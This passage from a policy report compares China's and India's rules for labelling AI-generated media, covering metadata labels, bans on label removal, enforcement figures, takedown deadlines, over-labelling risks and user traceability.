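The second label is a metadata field called "AIGC". It records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-made, who provided the generator, which platform distributed the file, and a unique number assigned by each company. Two spare fields can hold a code that protects the label against tampering, but companies don't have to use them. The standard's example is a 40-character hash. If the hash is made without a secret key, a forger could change the label and calculate a new hash to match.

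The AIGC field is therefore closer to plain IPTC metadata than to a C2PA manifest, and a screenshot destroys it. Chinese officials knew they were choosing a weak label. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, explained that watermarks are more robust but too complex for many small and medium-sized websites (*CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, translated by Geopolitechs). The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. China relies more on punishing people who remove labels than on making labels hard to remove.

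### Confirmed, possible and suspected

Platforms must check the metadata of each upload and sort AI content into three categories:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Value in the AIGC field |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-made | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
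| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

The platform then writes its own name and number into the file. This is much better than discarding metadata during resizing, because anyone who downloads the post should get a labelled copy. TikTok was the only platform in the September 2026 audit that consistently did something similar outside China. Its owner, ByteDance, also runs Douyin, the Chinese version of the app, so it may already have had the software.

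The file records only the latest platform. If someone makes a fake flood video with the AI app Doubao and posts it on Douyin, and someone else reposts it on Weibo, the final copy should name Doubao and Weibo but not Douyin. Yu said that recording every platform would require too much processing and storage.

Under the third category, platforms must label the suspected AI content they detect, but Yu said that the system doesn't make detection mandatory. A platform that checks less carefully therefore has less to label. If someone removes both labels and doesn't declare that the content is AI-generated, viewers get a warning only if the platform has chosen to run a good detector.

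### The ban and the market in removal

Article 10 forbids any organisation or person to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal labels, or to supply tools or services for doing so. Because the ban covers fabrication, putting a false AI label on a real video of a police beating could break it.

The Measures don't define "maliciously", but the word probably protects makers of ordinary photo editors and people who send a friend a screenshot. Researchers who publish code for removing labels are less protected, because the Measures contain no exception for security testing.

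Users can also lawfully get a file without a visible label by asking the generator's provider, which may agree if its terms explain the user's own duty to label. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The file still contains the metadata label, which the user can remove by taking a screenshot, at the risk of breaking Article 10.

Five months after the ban began, people were openly selling label removal. *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes what its reporters found when they searched Chinese shopping and social media sites for phrases such as "AI mark removal". Basic tools sold for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), and custom services cost thousands. Sellers had moved beyond cropping to cleaning metadata, repeatedly converting files between formats and reposting them across platforms. The report doesn't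 establish how well the tools work or how many people buy them, but a state news agency has little reason to exaggerate the failure of a government policy.

Experts told Xinhua that the penalties needed to be clearer. The Measures set none of their own and refer regulators to other laws.

### What the enforcement figures count

The first large action that the CAC disclosed under the new rules came in February 2026, according to Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*. It was one of several campaigns, and the CAC had already run one before the Measures took effect:

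| Announced | Target | Items removed | Accounts punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI misuse, including poor labelling | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| March 2026 | Short videos without required labels | Over 37,000 | Over 3,400 |
| May 2026 | Short videos, total since January | Over 520,000 | Over 68,000 |
| July 2026 | AI products and services, including poor labelling | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
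| September 2026 | False, violent or harmful AI content and impersonation | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

These figures can't be added together, because the May total, from Yicai Global (2026), probably includes the March one. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) reports that the March action also covered staged marketing and invented dramas, which may not involve AI. Even the February offences included impersonation and made-up stories, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026), so a label alone might not have made the posts compliant.

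The two largest totals are the least informative about labels. Xinhua's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026) lists missing labels as one of several targets in the July phase, alongside unregistered models and the poisoning of training data. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) covers the September phase. The CAC's own notice gave seven groups of example cases, none of which concerned removing a label. One group involved using AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with vulgar plots.

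Nobody knows how many unlabelled items the regulators missed. People in China made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). If, for illustration, 1% of them circulated without a label, the 543,000 removals would make up less than 3% of those 20 million clips. If only 0.1% did, they would make up 27%. A rising count of removals could also mean that regulators are looking harder, or that more people are breaking the rules.

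The figures for successful labelling have the same gap. Yu reported that by early 2026 the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items and given users over a billion labelled files, while the main platforms had put notices on more than 220 million posts. Many of the 150 billion items were probably chatbot answers that nobody posted. To calculate a compliance rate, the CAC would need to know how many AI items people posted, including those that platforms failed to recognise.

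An outside test could estimate that rate from a sample, as the upload audits of Instagram and other platforms did. No such audit of the Chinese platforms appears to have been published. The closest substitute is an official survey taken a month after the rules began, though users can't report labels that should have been there but weren't. In that survey, 76.4% of internet users said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% said the labels helped them recognise AI content.

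In April 2026, the CAC found that three ByteDance products, the apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, had not labelled AI content effectively. It ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, but gave no details of the penalties (Reuters, *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*, 2026). Yu had written in February that the mainstream platforms largely complied, so either he was too optimistic about ByteDance, one of the country's largest AI companies, or its labelling had got worse.

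The other case went to court in Beijing. A user had posted AI-generated videos claiming that a deceased livestreaming host had depended on pills and alcohol and had to work 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation, citing the missing AI label and the lack of sources. The videos were defamatory with or without a label, so the ruling doesn't show what a court would do about a missing label alone. The case also didn't involve a tool for removing labels.

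### India's rules for platforms

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended the Information Technology Rules on 10 February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply. Six days after the deadline, the ministry's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected references to criminal law in the published text.

The rules apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning images, video or audio, but not text, that a computer has created or altered so that they look or sound like a real person or event. The October 2025 draft was much broader. Tattle (2025), an Indian civic technology group, objected that it would cover brightness adjustments, social media filters and even text corrected by an AI spell-checker, so most online content would need a label. The final version exempts routine edits that don't change the meaning. It also drops the requirement that labels cover at least 10%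 of the content.

The law firm Nishith Desai Associates explains in *AI generated content and combating deepfakes* that the rules divide synthetic media into two classes. Platforms must try to prevent the first class, which is illegal even with a label and includes child abuse material, intimate images made without consent, forged documents and deceptive portrayals of real people or events. All other synthetic media needs a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata or another technical marker with a unique identifier.

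India's rule forbids platforms and AI services from enabling anyone to remove, alter or suppress labels on AI-generated media. Unlike China's ban, it doesn't apply to individuals, so someone who crops off a label on their own computer doesn't break it. An online removal service might be covered, but it is harder to say whether a program that people download and run themselves would be. It is also unclear whether a platform "enables" removal when it resizes a picture and the metadata disappears.

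The "permanent" metadata doesn't survive a screenshot, according to a spokesperson quoted in Entrepreneur India's *India’s New IT Rules Clamp Down On AI-Generated Content and Rampant Misuse*. The spokesperson added that Meta had warned a government committee about this and that the rules name no technical standard. Without a standard, generators may put the label where platforms don't check for it, as the March 2026 audit found.

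Social media platforms with more than five million users have further duties. They must:

1. ask uploaders whether a file is synthetic;
2. check the answer with suitable technical measures;
3. label the post if either the answer or the check shows that it is synthetic.

A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic media has failed in its legal duties and can lose its safe harbour, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. For a large company, losing that protection could be far more serious than California's penalty of $5,000 a day, because it exposes the platform to claims over the content itself.

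The amendments also shortened several deadlines:

| Task | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after an official order or other formal notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove sexual or nude images after the person shown complains | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve certain requests to remove other content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

*What has government laid down on AI labelling?* explains that these deadlines apply to all content, not only AI-generated posts. Two hours is reasonable when someone reports a fake nude of themselves, because strangers can copy the image quickly and the platform needs to judge little beyond what it shows. Three hours is much harder to defend for a disputed political post. According to the German broadcaster DW, Indian authorities can order the removal of content that breaks any of the country's laws,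 including those on national security and public order.

### Takedowns in court

The Indian government's August statement, reported in IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), lists the detection tools Saakshya and AI Vishleshak and a central portal, Sahyog, for removal notices. The government doesn't appear to have published any count of labelled posts, so evidence about compliance with the labelling rules is even scarcer than in China. The disputes so far have been about takedowns.

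Singh (2026) reports in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that officials have been making Meta and X remove posts with little transparency or legal recourse for users. In October, Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) explained a High Court decision that natural justice requires affected users to be told about takedown orders, although the rules don't require it.

On 25 November, Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, sued two ministries and Meta in the Delhi High Court. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, writes that Jain wants the court to strike down a central part of India's automated blocking system, and that the system has led to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms. Jain argues that Meta's software suppresses lawful political expression. The case is only days old,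 and it concerns blocking, so Jain could win without affecting the duty to label. It is unclear whether anyone has challenged that duty separately.

### Labelling too much

Nishith Desai Associates warns that Indian platforms may put AI labels on real content to be safe, because the rules don't explain how much a platform has to know before it loses its safe harbour protection. Platforms have an incentive to do this, since they could lose that protection by missing a fake, while a wrong label mostly harms the person who posted the real picture.

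Wrong labels could multiply quickly if a platform makes its detector more sensitive. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 1,000 uploads are synthetic, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. The platform then applies 95 correct labels and 18 wrong ones. If a more sensitive setting catches 99% of the fakes but flags 10% of the real uploads, the platform applies 99 correct labels and 90 wrong ones. It labels four more fakes but also 72 more real posts, and almost half of all its labels are wrong.

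The ministry responds that the definition covers only realistic content. Its guidance, described in Outlook Money's *AI assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*, exempts colour correction, noise reduction and similar edits. This addresses most of Tattle's objection to the draft, but it doesn't help a platform whose detector can't tell a colour correction from a fabricated face. It also remains unclear when the definition covers satire, because people disagree about what looks real.

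China's "suspected" category handles uncertainty better, since viewers learn that the platform is guessing. But a "suspected AI" notice could still discredit genuine footage, much as a forged watermark could. The Measures forbid people to harm others through improper labelling but don't set out a way to appeal a platform's label.

### Anonymity and tracing

Critics of such systems fear that labels meant to identify AI-generated media will also identify people. Tracing is one of China's declared aims. When the CAC announced the Measures, it said that labels would alert the public and support supervision and tracing, according to the Chinese website zgm.cn. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* quotes an engineer at the national computer emergency response centre who wrote of AI that is "auditable, supervised, and traceable".

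The AIGC field contains a number that the generator's provider assigned to the file, not the user's name. The 2022 provisions require providers to verify users' real identities, so a provider that keeps the right records can match a file to a person, and the authorities can ask it to. California also requires a unique identifier in its labels, but it doesn't make people register under their real names to use a generator.

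Tracing can speed up investigations. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that in one cross-border investigation of AI-generated fake news, the average time needed to find those responsible fell from 72 hours to 12. Faster tracing could also help victims of fraud recover money before it disappears. However, one investigation is weak evidence, and tracing also carries a risk. In its campaigns, the CAC treats parodies of classic novels as offences alongside fake disaster footage, and police could use the number to find a satirist as quickly as a fraudster.

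"Made by AI" and the name of the generator would be enough to alert viewers without that number, so only the second aim justifies a link to an individual. A professional fraudster can avoid that link or pay to have it removed, while an ordinary user who follows the rules stays traceable.

India's identifier appears less intrusive. According to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026), it must identify the platform's or AI service's computer resource, not the person who used it. But platforms must warn users that their identities may be disclosed to the victim if they make prohibited synthetic media. A woman has a strong claim to know who made a fake nude of her. The prohibition also covers deceptive portrayals of real people, so a minister shown in a realistic satirical video could ask who made it.
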